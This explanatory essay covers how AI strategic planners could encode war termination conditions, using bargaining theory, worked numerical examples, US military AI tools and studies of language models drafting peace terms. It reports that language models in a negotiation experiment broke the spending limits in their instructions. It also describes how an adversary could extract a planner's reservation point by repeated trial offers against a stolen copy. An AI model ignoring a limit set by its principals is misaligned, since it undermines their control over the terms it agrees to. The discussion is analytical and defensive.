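# Encoding war termination conditions for AI strategic planners

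## What ending a war involves and what AI planners do today

War termination is the study of how wars end, on what terms, after how much fighting and by whose decision. An AI planner proposes or selects military and political courses of action for a campaign or a whole war. It needs a termination condition, which is a stated test for when to stop fighting or recommend stopping. No public evidence so far shows an AI system deciding when a war ends, so claims about how one would do so rest on inference from historical cases, simulations and scholarship on human wars.

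### How wars end

Most wars end well short of one side's destruction. About 66 percent of all wars end in some kind of compromise, according to *Peace, Ceasefire, or Stalemate?*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Only 30 percent of wars between states end in victory for either side. CSIS defines compromise broadly, counting stalemates as well as ceasefires and peace agreements, and 40 percent of all wars end without any formal agreement.

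The figures are based on data from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish project that records armed conflicts worldwide. Kreutz (2021) gives the coding rules in the *UCDP Conflict Termination Dataset Codebook*. A conflict is active in any calendar year with at least 25 battle-related deaths, and an episode ends when the following year has fewer. It can end in a peace agreement, a ceasefire, victory for one side, the disappearance of a party, or "low activity", which means only that deaths fell below the threshold. Kreutz warns that the cause of the drop may be a successful military operation (which comes close to a victory), a turn to nonviolent methods, or a pause to explore talks. So some of the compromises in the 66 percent may well be undeclared defeats.

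Other counts vary with the period and the kind of conflict. Sweijs and Bertolini, in *How Wars End*, find a decisive outcome in only a fifth of wars since 1945, a ceasefire in almost a third and a peace agreement in a sixth. Vision of Humanity, the site that publishes the Global Peace Index, reports that decisive military victories fell from 49 percent of endings in the 1970s to under nine percent in the 2010s, and peace agreements from 23 percent to four. None of these counts puts victory above half, and most wars that ended in the 2010s seem to have trailed off without a decisive victory or a peace agreement.

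Several terms for a halt in fighting are easy to confuse. A ceasefire is any halt, an armistice is a formal military agreement to stop fighting, and a frozen conflict is a halt that lasts without a political settlement.

Many wars are also short. CSIS's *How Does It End?*, written early in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, reports that 26 percent of interstate wars since 1946 ended in less than 30 days and another 25 percent within a year. Those that ended within a month lasted eight days on average, and 44 percent of them closed with a ceasefire or peace agreement. Of the wars that lasted between a month and a year, 24 percent ended with a ceasefire. CSIS takes this to mean that the chance for diplomacy shrinks after the first month. But the shortest wars may have been smaller disputes from the start, and the two percentages are not directly comparable because only the 44 percent includes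 peace agreements. Still, if a quarter of interstate wars end within a month, a termination condition that staff start drafting after the fighting begins may come too late to matter.

### The bargaining model of war

For a long time, scholars explained war by what the winner stood to gain, and victory is likewise the obvious objective to give an AI planner. *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025) describes how the scholarship changed from the mid-1990s, when researchers began to ask why two states would lose lives and money to reach an outcome they could have agreed on beforehand. This question led to the bargaining model of war, which treats war as a costly part of bargaining that ends when both sides prefer an available settlement to more fighting. *Exploring the Bargaining Model of War* (Reiter, 2003) describes the start, conduct, end and consequences of a war as a single bargaining process,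 so the same calculation applies before the fighting starts and throughout it.

Take two states, A and B, in dispute over something worth 100 to each of them, say a province whose land and revenue they can divide in any proportion. If they fight to the finish, A wins the whole of it with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. The war would cost A 10 and B 15, in the same units. What each can expect from fighting is then:

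- A: 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50
- B: 0.4 × 100 − 15 = 25

A accepts any share of 50 or more. B needs at least 25, so it will concede up to 75. The bargaining range is the set of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting on, which here means a share for A between 50 and 75.

| A's share | A's gain over fighting | B's share | B's gain over fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | −5 | 55 | +30 |
| 50 | 0 | 50 | +25 |
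| 60 | +10 | 40 | +15 |
| 75 | +25 | 25 | 0 |
| 80 | +30 | 20 | −5 |

The range is 25 wide, the sum of the two sides' costs. Peace saves those costs, and the two sides bargain over who gets the saving. Greater strength shifts the range without shrinking it. If A's chance of winning were 0.8, the range would run from 70 to 95. This illustrates Lake and Wan's general claim that power affects who gains more from a settlement but not the probability of war.

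When a side decides whether to keep fighting, the only costs that matter are those still to come. Its continuation value is what it expects to gain from fighting on, minus those costs. This value sets its reservation point, the worst settlement it would accept. Suppose A has already lost 10, has a 0.6 chance of winning a prize worth 100, and expects to lose another 10. Its reservation point is 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50. A planner that tried to recover the earlier loss would hold out for 60 and reject an offer of 55, even though A can expect only 50 from fighting on.

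The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to value the stake, estimate the odds, and forecast both sides' costs. The model also treats each state as a single rational decision-maker. Lake and Wan call doubts about decision-makers' rationality the theory's major challenge, and they point to research on leaders whose incentives differ from their state's.

### Why anyone fights

If a range like this exists whenever war is costly, two rational states should never need to fight. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, set out this puzzle and gave the theory much of its present form. The two main answers are private information and the commitment problem.

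States know things about their own strength and resolve that their enemies do not, and they have reasons to mislead, because the side that looks stronger gets better terms. In Lake and Wan's example, revealing a battle plan might persuade the likely loser to concede, but it would also ruin the plan. In the worked example, suppose B underrates A's army and puts A's chance of winning at 0.3, while A puts it at 0.6. B now expects 70 − 15 = 55 from a war and will concede no more than 45. A wants at least 50, so no settlement satisfies both. With joint costs of 25 on a stake of 100, a range of acceptable settlements exists until the two estimates are more than 0.25 apart. Fighting can bring the estimates closer together, but it brings further losses.

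A commitment problem arises when a side cannot credibly promise to keep a settlement once its power or incentives change. This may happen even when both sides agree on every number. Suppose both know that after a pause A's chance of winning will rise to 0.9. A would then reject any share below 80, leaving B with at most 20, but B can expect 25 by fighting today.

Lake and Wan also list indivisible stakes, such as holy sites. Many scholars doubt that these are truly indivisible, because one side can usually compensate the other with something else.

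More computing power does not remove the two main obstacles to ending a war, which are hidden information and the difficulty of committing to a deal. Lake and Wan note that outside observers cannot see what the belligerents hide from each other, and an AI planner has the same problem with the enemy's secrets. A planner that accurately forecasts shifts in power might only give its side a clearer reason to distrust the other's commitment to a deal.

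### What AI planning systems do at the end of 2026

The public record is fullest for the United States, and it mixes statements by officials, reporting from unnamed sources and sales talk. It centres on the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence feeds on a digital map. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that computer-vision models mark possible targets in live satellite or drone video. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user picks one of these targets, sees which strike assets are nearby and compares the options by measures such as time to strike. Every US combatant command uses Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), which drew on a memo about giving the system stable funding. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*,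 reported that a Pentagon official put the number of users above 100,000.

US military officials say AI speeds up their staff's work. During the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026, Defense One (2026) reported that Admiral Charles Cooper of Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, said his planners found AI could do hours or days of their work in seconds. Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, built dozens of small AI applications during that war. Its chief data and AI officer described them to Vincent (2026) in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, and The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* relays the details. One tool summarised diplomatic cables about bases and overflight rights. Another gave the commander a digest of the past 24 hours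 in about 15 seconds, which had taken four or five people hours. The Transportation Command figures come from that officer, and The Vanguard USA found no second source for the number of applications.

The Department of War, the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense, also announced an Agent Network in June 2026. Its software agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and give commanders options within seconds. The department says the network does not autonomously select or strike targets. The trade outlet MeriTalk adds that the agents are meant to support both operational planning and "predictive targeting" under human supervision. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, noted continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents.

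Officials have said much less about Claude, Anthropic's language model. In September 2026 they described a plan to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic's products by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A department spokesperson later confirmed to MeriTalk that the department had stopped using them, after a dispute over the company's objections to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). Officials have in effect confirmed that the military used Claude, but not what it used Claude for.

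Manson reported for Bloomberg that Maven had integrated Claude. In March, CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* cited unnamed sources who said that the military was probably using Claude in the Iran operation. One of them said that its main task was to sift and summarise intelligence reports, and that people still ran the targeting process. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*, a Polish report that relays the BBC, describes a larger role. The BBC's sources said that Claude and other language models inside Maven helped identify potential targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors, and that this work continued until the week before the department's announcement.

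Vendors make the largest claims. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours, according to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*. That would be a thousandfold saving in labour, assuming eight-hour working days, but the figure comes from the company that sells the system. Thunderforge comes closer to planning a whole campaign. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced it in March 2025, with Scale AI as lead contractor, to bring AI agents into planning at the level of a theatre of war. In a paper on "agentic warfare", Scale AI argues that agents are ready to help at the point of decision, where manual analysis slows planning. It compares the advantage to making three moves for every one by the opponent in chess, a game that, unlike war,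 has a rule for when it is over.

Army researchers run COA-GPT, an experimental testbed for AI-assisted battlefield planning. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* identifies the clear communication of intent to machines as a major scientific hurdle. Part of the team's answer is to let leaders draw on a shared map, but it is much harder to draw the terms for ending a war than to show a machine where to go.

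### What a termination condition has to settle

According to the public record, these systems help people choose among targets, movements and plans, but none weighs peace terms. Research on AI and the use of force, including the wargame experiments with language models, has also dealt mostly with how wars start and escalate. A termination condition must specify what is acceptable, when to stop, and who decides.

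When a war has a single stake, the reservation point determines which settlements a side will accept. Real wars involve several issues at once, such as territory, prisoners and weapons, so the planner needs a settlement set, which is all the combinations of terms its side would accept. A badly chosen objective can leave that set empty. A victory-probability objective scores a win as 1 and every other outcome as 0, so A's planner in the worked example would rate fighting at 0.6 and a settlement that gave A three quarters of the province at 0. A demand for unconditional surrender, an end to fighting in which the loser gets no agreed terms, also rules out every division in the bargaining range.

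A side with an acceptable offer must still decide whether to keep fighting, because another month might bring a better one. The marginal gain is how much one more period of fighting would improve the expected settlement, and a stopping rule compares this gain with the losses from that period. If A can have 60 today and expects another month of fighting to raise that to 63 but cause losses worth 5, A should sign today.

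Formal authority partly determines who decides to end a war. Department policy requires humans to select all targets, and a similar rule could reserve the order to halt a war for a named office. The strike that hit a girls' school in Iran on February 28 suggests that such authority can give people little real control. According to Defense One, a preliminary investigation found that the building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base and that the Defense Intelligence Agency had missed the change. Defense One concluded that Maven lets targeting run faster than people can check the steps. Clubic reports that Sankar thinks human error is likely and rejects the charge that staff relied too heavily on the AI. A decision to end a war allows more time than a strike does, but the person making it would still depend on the planner's estimate of what more fighting will bring. That person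 may also have a personal stake in the decision. A leader who expects to lose office, or worse, after anything short of victory may gamble for resurrection, which means continuing a risky war despite poor average results because only a win would save them.

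## Reservation points and the set of acceptable settlements

To judge a peace offer, a planner needs to know its side's reservation point, the minimum it should accept, which equals the continuation value of fighting on. Governments at war rarely state this value. They announce aims, make demands and promise victory, and an AI planner that took its minimum from any of these would set the wrong threshold for accepting an offer.

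### Aims, demands and victory

In the worked example, A's war aim may be the whole province and its opening demand 85, which leaves room for concessions, but its reservation point is 50. B will concede no more than 75, so if staff entered the opening demand as A's minimum, the planner would reject every division that B could accept.

A side's military success may not match the terms it gets. Tuck, in *Theoretical Perspectives on the Ending of Wars*, cites the American war in Vietnam to show that an army can win most of its engagements and still lose strategically. He also describes how Field Marshal Hindenburg had by 1918 recast Germany's objective as avoiding surrender. Hindenburg held that a beaten Germany would be no worse off than one that accepted everything at once. If so, bad news from the front can never make the terms acceptable, because any chance of something better favours fighting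 on. A planner with Hindenburg's values, including his disregard for the lives lost by fighting on, would have reached the same conclusion without making any errors in its calculations.

### Why the number goes stale

*Why Wars End* (Oberst 1992), a student paper at the US Army War College, models the decision to stop with three variables: the probability of each possible settlement, its utility (how much the side values it) and the cost of continuing. Other influences, such as public support or the capacity to mobilise, act through these variables. A change in any of the three moves the reservation point.

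| What changes for A | Expected value of fighting on | Smallest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 | 50% |
| A failed offensive cuts its chance of winning to 0.45 | 0.45 × 100 − 10 = 35 | 35% |
| New enemy air defences raise its remaining costs to 25 | 0.6 × 100 − 25 = 35 | 35% |
| The province comes to be worth 200 to A | 0.6 × 200 − 10 = 110 | 55% |

A planner that kept its reservation point at 50 after the failed offensive would reject an offer of 40 to fight for an expected 35. If A's chance of winning had instead risen to 0.8, the same planner would accept an offer of 55 even though fighting was worth 70.

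A side's reservation point depends on its future odds, which nobody can verify. Tuck gives the example of Afghanistan between 2012 and 2014. The foreign coalition wanted a settlement before it withdrew most of its troops in 2014, but the Taliban expected to be stronger after the withdrawal and had little reason to negotiate. An analyst who estimated the Taliban's reservation point from the current battlefield would have put it too low. Chance events can also change the odds. Frederick the Great's bleak position improved in 1762 when the Russian empress Elizabeth died and Peter III, who favoured Prussia, took the throne.

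Tracking what the stake is worth is harder still. Tuck argues that sacrifice can create value, because a society expects more from the peace as losses mount, and politicians may encourage this by presenting land as a matter of national honour. Leaders may also fear that allies and other enemies will read a compromise as weakness, and this fear tends to grow with the losses. Past losses alone should not raise A's minimum, but if they have made the province more precious to A's citizens, the minimum really has risen. Mistakenly counting past losses and a real change of values look alike from the outside, because in both cases A's government asks for more after a bloody year. Someone has to tell the planner which it is, and officials have good reason to pass off the error as a change of values.

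For these reasons, a planner should store the inputs to the calculation, with the date of each estimate and the office that supplied it, and recalculate before it evaluates any offer.

### Territory, guarantees and prisoners

Oberst notes that most wars settle only a few of the disputes between two states, so even a settlement that covers several issues seldom covers all of them.

Suppose A's government gives territory a weight of 0.5, security guarantees 0.3 and prisoners 0.2. Staff score each package of terms from 0 to 100 on every issue and calculate the weighted sum. On the same scale, A expects 55 from fighting on. The government also treats a guarantee of the new border by outside powers as non-negotiable, which rules out any package that scores below 40 on security guarantees.

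| Package | Territory | Guarantees | Prisoners | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong guarantee | 40 | 80 | 80 | 20 + 24 + 16 = 60 |
| More land | 70 | 50 | 50 | 35 + 15 + 10 = 60 |
| Land without a guarantee | 100 | 0 | 60 | 50 + 0 + 12 = 62 |

The strong-guarantee and more-land packages are worth the same to A, so A can let B choose between them. Suppose B wants the opposite of A on every issue, but with weights of 0.7 for territory, 0.1 for guarantees and 0.2 for prisoners. The strong-guarantee package is worth 48 to B and the more-land package 36. If B expects 40 from fighting on, only the strong-guarantee package can end the war. A planner that encoded A's favourite terms but not its whole settlement set might never propose it.

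The package without a guarantee has the highest sum, so a planner that relied on the sum would recommend signing it. The government would refuse, because B could take the land back a year later. A weighted sum lets a gain on one issue make up for any loss on another, at a fixed rate. It also treats the value of land as independent of the guarantee that protects it.

The weights are open to dispute, and an analyst who sets them is making a partly political choice. If A's government moved a tenth of the total weight from territory to guarantees, the package without a guarantee would fall from 62 to 52 and be rejected instead of approved. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, observe that states rarely pursue one measurable objective. Security, legitimacy, economic advantage and political survival at home may all count at once, so defining success is partly a political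 act.

### Constraints, rankings and examples

The simplest fix is a hard constraint, which the planner checks before it adds up the scores. A minimum of 40 for guarantees rules out the offending package, and officials can read and audit the rule. But the same minimum also rejects a package that scores 39 on guarantees, however generous its other terms are. Each ministry will want its own red line, and a handful of them can leave no acceptable settlement, in which case the planner will never recommend peace. The war itself can also create red lines. Tuck notes that a war over something tangible, such as land, can turn into a war over values, in which a belligerent focuses on the goal and neglects its losses.

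Officials could instead rank whole packages from best to worst and place "fighting on" somewhere in the order. Every package above it is acceptable. Because officials judge each package as a whole, they can account for land being worth less without a guarantee. The order of the packages may even stay the same after a defeat at the front, with only "fighting on" changing place. The main drawback is the labour, since three issues with five levels each give 125 packages and 7,750 pairs to compare. A ranking also omits how much better one package is than the next, so the planner cannot determine whether a better package is worth the risk of waiting for it.

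With elicited examples, officials accept or reject a few dozen sample packages, and software fits a rule to their answers. This takes less work than a full ranking and can pick up preferences that nobody has put into words. However, the rule is a guess for real offers that differ from the samples. Officials who reject a package in an exercise may also accept it later if the war goes badly.

The methods probably work best together. A government could set one or two constraints, fit the weights to officials' answers about some packages, and use other packages to test whether the weights reproduce the officials' verdicts. A package with land but no guarantee, for example, would have shown that the weights in the table were wrong.

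### Termination criteria in US doctrine

American planners already write down conditions for ending operations, which US joint doctrine calls termination criteria. The president or the secretary of defense approves these criteria, and forces must meet them before an operation can end. The *Campaign Planning Primer* (2010), a handbook for military planners, places "Termination of Joint Operations" under mission analysis, in the same step as end states, objectives and initial effects. Planners complete this step before they develop and compare courses of action, so later changes in odds, costs and values can make the criteria outdated.

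Outsiders cannot easily check whether the term survives in the current edition of Joint Publication 5-0, the manual on joint planning, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Home* shows the public a few documents and keeps the full list behind a login for holders of a military access card. According to the page, doctrine is official advice and the commander's judgement comes first. A designer who copied a criterion from doctrine into an AI planner would turn that advice into a rule, unless the commander could override it.

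A machine could check some criteria better than others. Satellite images could show whether enemy tanks have pulled back behind a river, provided that someone has defined "pulled back" and the enemy cannot hide the tanks. Judging whether a neighbour's army can now hold the border alone requires a forecast. Deciding whether the enemy "no longer threatens the region" requires both a forecast and a judgement, which no sensor can provide, about how much threat is tolerable.

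Even a criterion that a machine can check perfectly differs from a reservation point, because it describes conditions on the ground and omits the losses incurred in reaching them. A planner bound by the river criterion would keep fighting after its losses exceeded the value of the territory, and would ignore an offer that gave it most of that territory.

### When to accept an offer

Computer scientists who build negotiating software study the narrower problem of when a program should accept the current offer. Under a common rule, the program accepts an offer that is at least as good as the one it would make next. Under another, it accepts an offer that beats the expected value of waiting.

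Suppose B offers A 60, and A's next planned demand is 65. Under the next-offer rule, A refuses because the offer is below that demand. The rule needs no forecast about the enemy, and it keeps a program from refusing 66 and then asking for 65. But it ties acceptance to the program's own schedule of concessions. A planner that concedes too slowly will refuse good offers, and one that concedes too fast will accept bad ones unless the reservation point also serves as a floor.

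The waiting rule does need a forecast. Say that another month brings a 40 percent chance of an offer of 70, a 40 percent chance that the 60 stays on the table, and a 20 percent chance that talks collapse and A has to fight to the finish for 50. The month itself costs A 4. Waiting is then worth:

0.4 × 70 + 0.4 × 60 + 0.2 × 50 − 4 = 58

A should take the 60. A expects only 50 from fighting to the finish, but its continuation value is 58 while it can fight and talk at the same time. Its reservation point is therefore 58, and it should refuse an offer of 55.

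The forecast is much less reliable in war than in a sale. According to Tuck, an enemy might open talks in bad faith to test resolve, gain recognition as an equal, sway opinion, or engineer a breakdown and blame the other side. The 40 percent chance of a better offer may be the least reliable number in the calculation, and people die during the wait for that offer.

### Draft settlements for Ukraine

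CSIS's *Machine Learning Meets War Termination* shows how language models can help draft settlement terms. The think tank's Futures Lab loaded the full texts of 333 peace agreements from 1989 to 2018, compiled by the Uppsala programme, into Donovan, a data-analysis platform from Scale AI. It also loaded 79 news articles about possible talks between Russia and Ukraine, which it had assembled with Ukrainian researchers. The lab then used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the documents for relevant passages and a language model writes its answer from them. This method reduces a model's tendency to invent facts.

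The researchers planned the order of their questions. They asked the model for the common features of past agreements, then for the main points of the Ukraine articles, then for likely obstacles to a deal, and finally for three draft settlements.

| Draft | Troops and territory | Security terms | Outside help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimalist | Ceasefire and Russian withdrawal; rival claims left open | None | None |
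| Moderate | Ceasefire, withdrawal and a buffer zone; Ukraine recovers some of its prewar land | Non-aggression pact; Ukrainian neutrality | Monitoring and technical assistance |
| Comprehensive | Russia leaves disputed territory and recognises Ukraine's sovereignty over it | Mutual defence pact between Ukraine and Russia | Monitoring and technical assistance |

The drafts are labelled by how much they cover, which is a poor guide to how easily the two sides could agree on them. Even the minimalist draft has Russia withdraw its forces, a very large concession, while leaving Ukraine with no protection against their return. It closely resembles the package of land without a guarantee. The comprehensive draft also provides for accountability for war crimes, but it ties Ukraine to a defence pact with its invader.

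The team then asked for a version closer to Ukraine's interests. The model dropped the pact and let Ukraine join NATO later, but also kept the country "nonaligned". CSIS could not see how to reconcile the two. Early drafts had also handled the territorial disputes inconsistently until the researchers changed their prompts.

CSIS reports that the model's main themes, such as security guarantees and outside monitoring, match the scholarship on peace agreements. This is weak evidence of insight, because the model may have learned that scholarship in training, and the study does not compare the model's answers with and without the documents. The study also does not test whether anyone would accept the drafts. It does not estimate what Russia or Ukraine expected from fighting on, so it cannot show that any draft falls within either side's settlement set. The 333 agreements cannot show this either,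 because they record only the terms the parties signed, and a reservation point lies somewhere between those terms and the offers the parties refused.

CSIS itself warns that, without precise prompting, such drafts may default to compromises that serve neither American nor Ukrainian interests. The researchers had to add the preference for Ukraine after seeing what the model produced without it.

### Whether models keep to a limit

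Once a government has set a minimum, a planner has to respect it. Some of the nearest evidence on whether it will comes from *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu et al., 2025), in which language models haggled with one another as buyers and sellers of consumer goods. Some overspent or accepted unreasonable deals. Newer models may do better, and a shopping budget is a much simpler limit than a settlement set. Still, the experiment shows that a model may not keep to a limit in its instructions.

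Evaluators could run a similar test on an AI planner. They could give it a reservation point of 50, present offers of 45 and 55 many times with different wording and under different kinds of pressure, and count the errors in each direction. A planner that refuses 55 prolongs a war, and one that accepts 45 gives away something its government would have fought for. Evaluators could test the constraint by offering packages with and without the non-negotiable term. Pozniak and Sania recommend the general approach of splitting foreign-policy work into small, testable tasks and having people recombine the results. Such evaluations seem to be rare. Pozniak and Sania screened nearly 80,000 records of work published from 2018 to April 2026 and found only 12 relevant papers. Passing the test would show that a planner can keep to a reservation point of 50, but not whether 50 was the right number.

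### Prediction and judgement

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argue in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that choosing such values remains a human task. They reason that as machine learning makes prediction easier, the good data and judgement about what matters and why that prediction depends on become more valuable. Because information in war is often poor and people often disagree about goals, Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to make people more important there. In Oberst's scheme, the chance of winning is a prediction and utility is a judgement. Data might help a planner estimate how many soldiers will be lost in another month of fighting, but it can't determine whether the province is worth those losses.

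Software can learn judgements from people's choices, as it does from elicited examples, but this works best for routine decisions with thousands of cases. A government ends few wars, and each ending reflects the officials and circumstances of its time.

A stronger objection is that human judgement about war is often vague and would improve if people had to state it. Tuck describes war aims as frequently undeclared, diffuse or badly judged. Ministers who have to say how much territory they would trade for a guarantee may find that they disagree, and it is better to find this out before an offer arrives. Pozniak and Sania likewise want evaluations to reward systems that make trade-offs visible and preserve uncertainty. But this is a reason to press people to decide, and it doesn't give the planner values of its own to decide with.

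### The danger of writing it down

An enemy would also have reason to steal an explicit reservation point. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect data and judgement to become targets in strategic competition, and few judgements would interest an enemy more than the worst terms a government would sign. Belligerents already take care to hide those terms, and Tuck notes that they avoid any sign of wanting the war to end.

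In the worked example, an even split of the bargaining range would give A 62.5. If B learns that A will settle for 50, it can offer 51 and keep the rest. A would then lose 11.5 from the leak, which is more than the 10 it expected to lose by fighting.

B could find the planner's minimum without the file by raising its offer one point at a time until the planner accepts, although B would suffer further fighting in the meantime. With a stolen working copy of the planner, B could make trial offers in private, halve the remaining interval each time, and locate the minimum to within one point in seven offers. Pozniak and Sania warn that ministries and allies that share vendors and model families may also share their failures, so a trick that extracts one government's minimum might work on several.

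A's government could keep its reservation point out of the planner and have a few officials compare each offer with that point by hand. The planner would then only estimate what fighting on is likely to bring. That estimate would need almost as much protection, because an enemy that learned it could work out the least that A should accept.

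## What fighting reveals and when it has revealed enough

A's reservation point depends on how strong A thinks B is, and each battle gives A a reason to revise that opinion. Scholars who use the bargaining model therefore treat much of the fighting in a war as a destructive way to learn. If they are right, A should stop fighting once nothing more it could learn would change its decision.

### Learning from a battle

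Suppose A thinks that B's army is equally likely to be strong or weak. A wins a battle with probability 0.4 against a strong enemy and 0.7 against a weak one. A then loses the first battle. A strong enemy would win it 60 percent of the time and a weak one 30 percent, so the result is twice as likely if B is strong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new chance that B is strong:

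(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.30 ÷ 0.45 = 2/3

A second defeat doubles the odds again, from 2 to 1 to 4 to 1, which is a chance of four fifths.

Treating the same probabilities as A's chance of winning the whole war turns these beliefs into terms. With 100 at stake, A can expect 40 against a strong enemy and 70 against a weak one, before costs. Its expected share falls from 55 to 50 to 46 with successive defeats. A's reservation point is this share minus its remaining costs of 10, which are held constant for simplicity.

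| Results so far | Chance that B is strong | A's expected share | A's reservation point | Reservation point if A wins the next battle | If A loses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 55 | 45 | 49.1 | 40 |
| One defeat | 67% | 50 | 40 | 44 | 36 |
| Two defeats | 80% | 46 | 36 | 39.1 | 33.3 |

Before the first battle, A has a 55 percent chance of rising to 49.1 and a 45 percent chance of falling to 40, for an average of 45, its starting value. A planner cannot expect a battle to raise this value on average, so the information is useful only if it helps A choose between signing and fighting on.

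### When another battle cannot change the answer

Suppose B offers A 42 and would offer the same whether it was strong or weak, so A learns nothing from the offer. A refuses at first because fighting is worth 45. After one defeat, fighting is worth only 40, less than the offer, but a win in the next battle would raise A's reservation point to 44, and A would refuse again. After two defeats, even a win would raise it only to 39.1. A will prefer the 42 whatever happens in the third battle, so it would suffer the harm of fighting and then sign the same agreement.

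Under the resulting termination condition, the planner stops when the current offer would still be better than fighting on after any plausible result of the next battle. Someone has to set a numerical threshold for "plausible", because a long enough run of victories could reverse almost any decision. After two defeats, A has a 23 percent chance of winning the next two battles, which would put its reservation point at 43. Looking two battles ahead would therefore show that the planner's decision might still change. But the change would gain A only 1 point, or about 0.2 points on average given the 23 percent chance, and few real battles would cause A such small losses.

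A may do better to stop sooner once the losses from another battle are counted. After one defeat, A has an even chance of winning the next battle, and a win would make fighting on worth 2 more than the offer. The information from that battle is therefore worth 1. If the battle would reduce A's payoff by 4, A should accept the offer of 42 now. This calculation assumes that B leaves its offer open, but B may well lower it after a victory.

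### Learning from a refused offer

A can also learn by proposing terms and watching B's response. If B expects to lose 15 by fighting to the finish, a strong B can expect a net 45 from the war (60 − 15) and a weak B only 15 (30 − 15). An offer of 45 would satisfy either, but it would give a weak B three times what it needs, so A is tempted to offer less first.

A weak B could refuse the lower offer and pretend to be strong. Suppose refusing would bring it 45 after one more battle, but it would lose 8 in the fighting. Pretending is worth 37, so A has to offer slightly more, say 38. If a strong B would lose only 3 in the battle, waiting is worth 42 to it, so it refuses the 38. A refusal therefore shows A that B is strong. From battles alone, A would need seven defeats in a row to be 99 percent sure.

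The low offer saves A money if B is weak. If B is strong, A ends up conceding 45 and also loses 4 in the battle. On average the low offer costs A:

- before any battle: 1/2 × 38 + 1/2 × 49 = 43.5
- after one defeat: 1/3 × 38 + 2/3 × 49 = 45.3

If A offers 45 at once, it loses 45. So A should start with the low offer, but after one defeat it should concede the 45 and end the war, even though there is still a one in three chance that B is weak.

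The two sides could have settled from the beginning. A and a strong B each needed 45, which left 10 to share. A risked a battle because it hoped to concede less.

### What each model adds

The main idea in this line of work comes from the political scientist Harrison Wagner's *Bargaining and War* (2000). The student notes in Wikisum's *Wagner* quote his complaint that earlier models either assumed that bargaining stops when war begins or did not explain the basis of each side's expectations. In Wagner's model, the two sides keep making offers while they fight. He compared limited fighting to an experiment in which states test competing hypotheses about how a fight to the finish would end. Slantchev (2002) says in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium in a Stochastic Bargaining Model* that Wagner proposed his model without analysing it.

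In 2002, Darren Filson and Suzanne Werner published a model in which each battle also uses up resources, and a state whose resources fall below a threshold is defeated. The attacker does not know its chance of winning a battle and makes all the offers, as A does in the example above. War can begin because the attacker underestimates the defender, who then fights to show that it need not concede so much. The model has only two types of defender and at most two battles. In *The Dynamics of Bargaining and War* (2007), Filson and Werner call their earlier environments simple.

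*The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (Slantchev, 2003) models a war in which both sides make offers and each battle is fought over a military objective. A side that captures every objective can impose its terms, so a victory improves the winner's position as well as its opinion of its chances. This may be why governments so often try to win something just before they negotiate. The model also covers conflicting evidence. An enemy that makes an outrageous demand appears strong, but if it then loses a battle, the other side becomes more optimistic again.

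Slantchev's principle of convergence holds that fighting stops being useful once it no longer conveys information. The two sides need only agree on how likely each outcome is, not on who would eventually win. A weak state may even start a war it expects to lose, because a stronger opponent that overestimates it will make concessions to avoid a long fight. In the example, a weak B gets 38, though it could expect only 15 from war. Slantchev also finds that wars last longer when the possible enemy types differ more in strength and when the sides care more about the future.

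Slantchev later learned of an error in the proof of his main result. In a correction, *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, Slantchev (2006) reports that the conclusions survive, but that patient enemies of different strengths will often make the same impossible demand, so the other side can't learn from it how strong its enemy is. In his numerical example, one side starts out believing there is a 10 percent chance that its enemy is strong. A defeat raises that estimate to 27 percent and a victory lowers it to 2 percent. When it holds six of ten objectives, this side keeps trying low offers as long as its estimate is no higher than 30 percent. Above that, it offers what a strong enemy would accept, so, like A, it settles before it is certain.

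*Bargaining and Learning While Fighting* (Powell, 2004) distinguishes two things a state might keep secret, its costs of fighting and its military strength, and allows any number of offers between battles. If only the costs are secret, the sides can settle without a battle, provided they can exchange enough offers first. If strength is secret, they may have to fight at least once.

### Why learning can take years

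Governments can exchange offers every day, so it is odd that learning can take years. In *Armed Conflict Bargaining*, Fearon and Jin (2021) build on Powell's distinction to explain the delay.

Suppose B's only secret is how much the war costs it. A makes a low offer, and B knows that A can make a better one tomorrow, so B waits. A gains almost nothing by starting low, so it moves quickly to terms that even the toughest enemy would accept. In this model, the length of the war approaches zero as the time between offers does.

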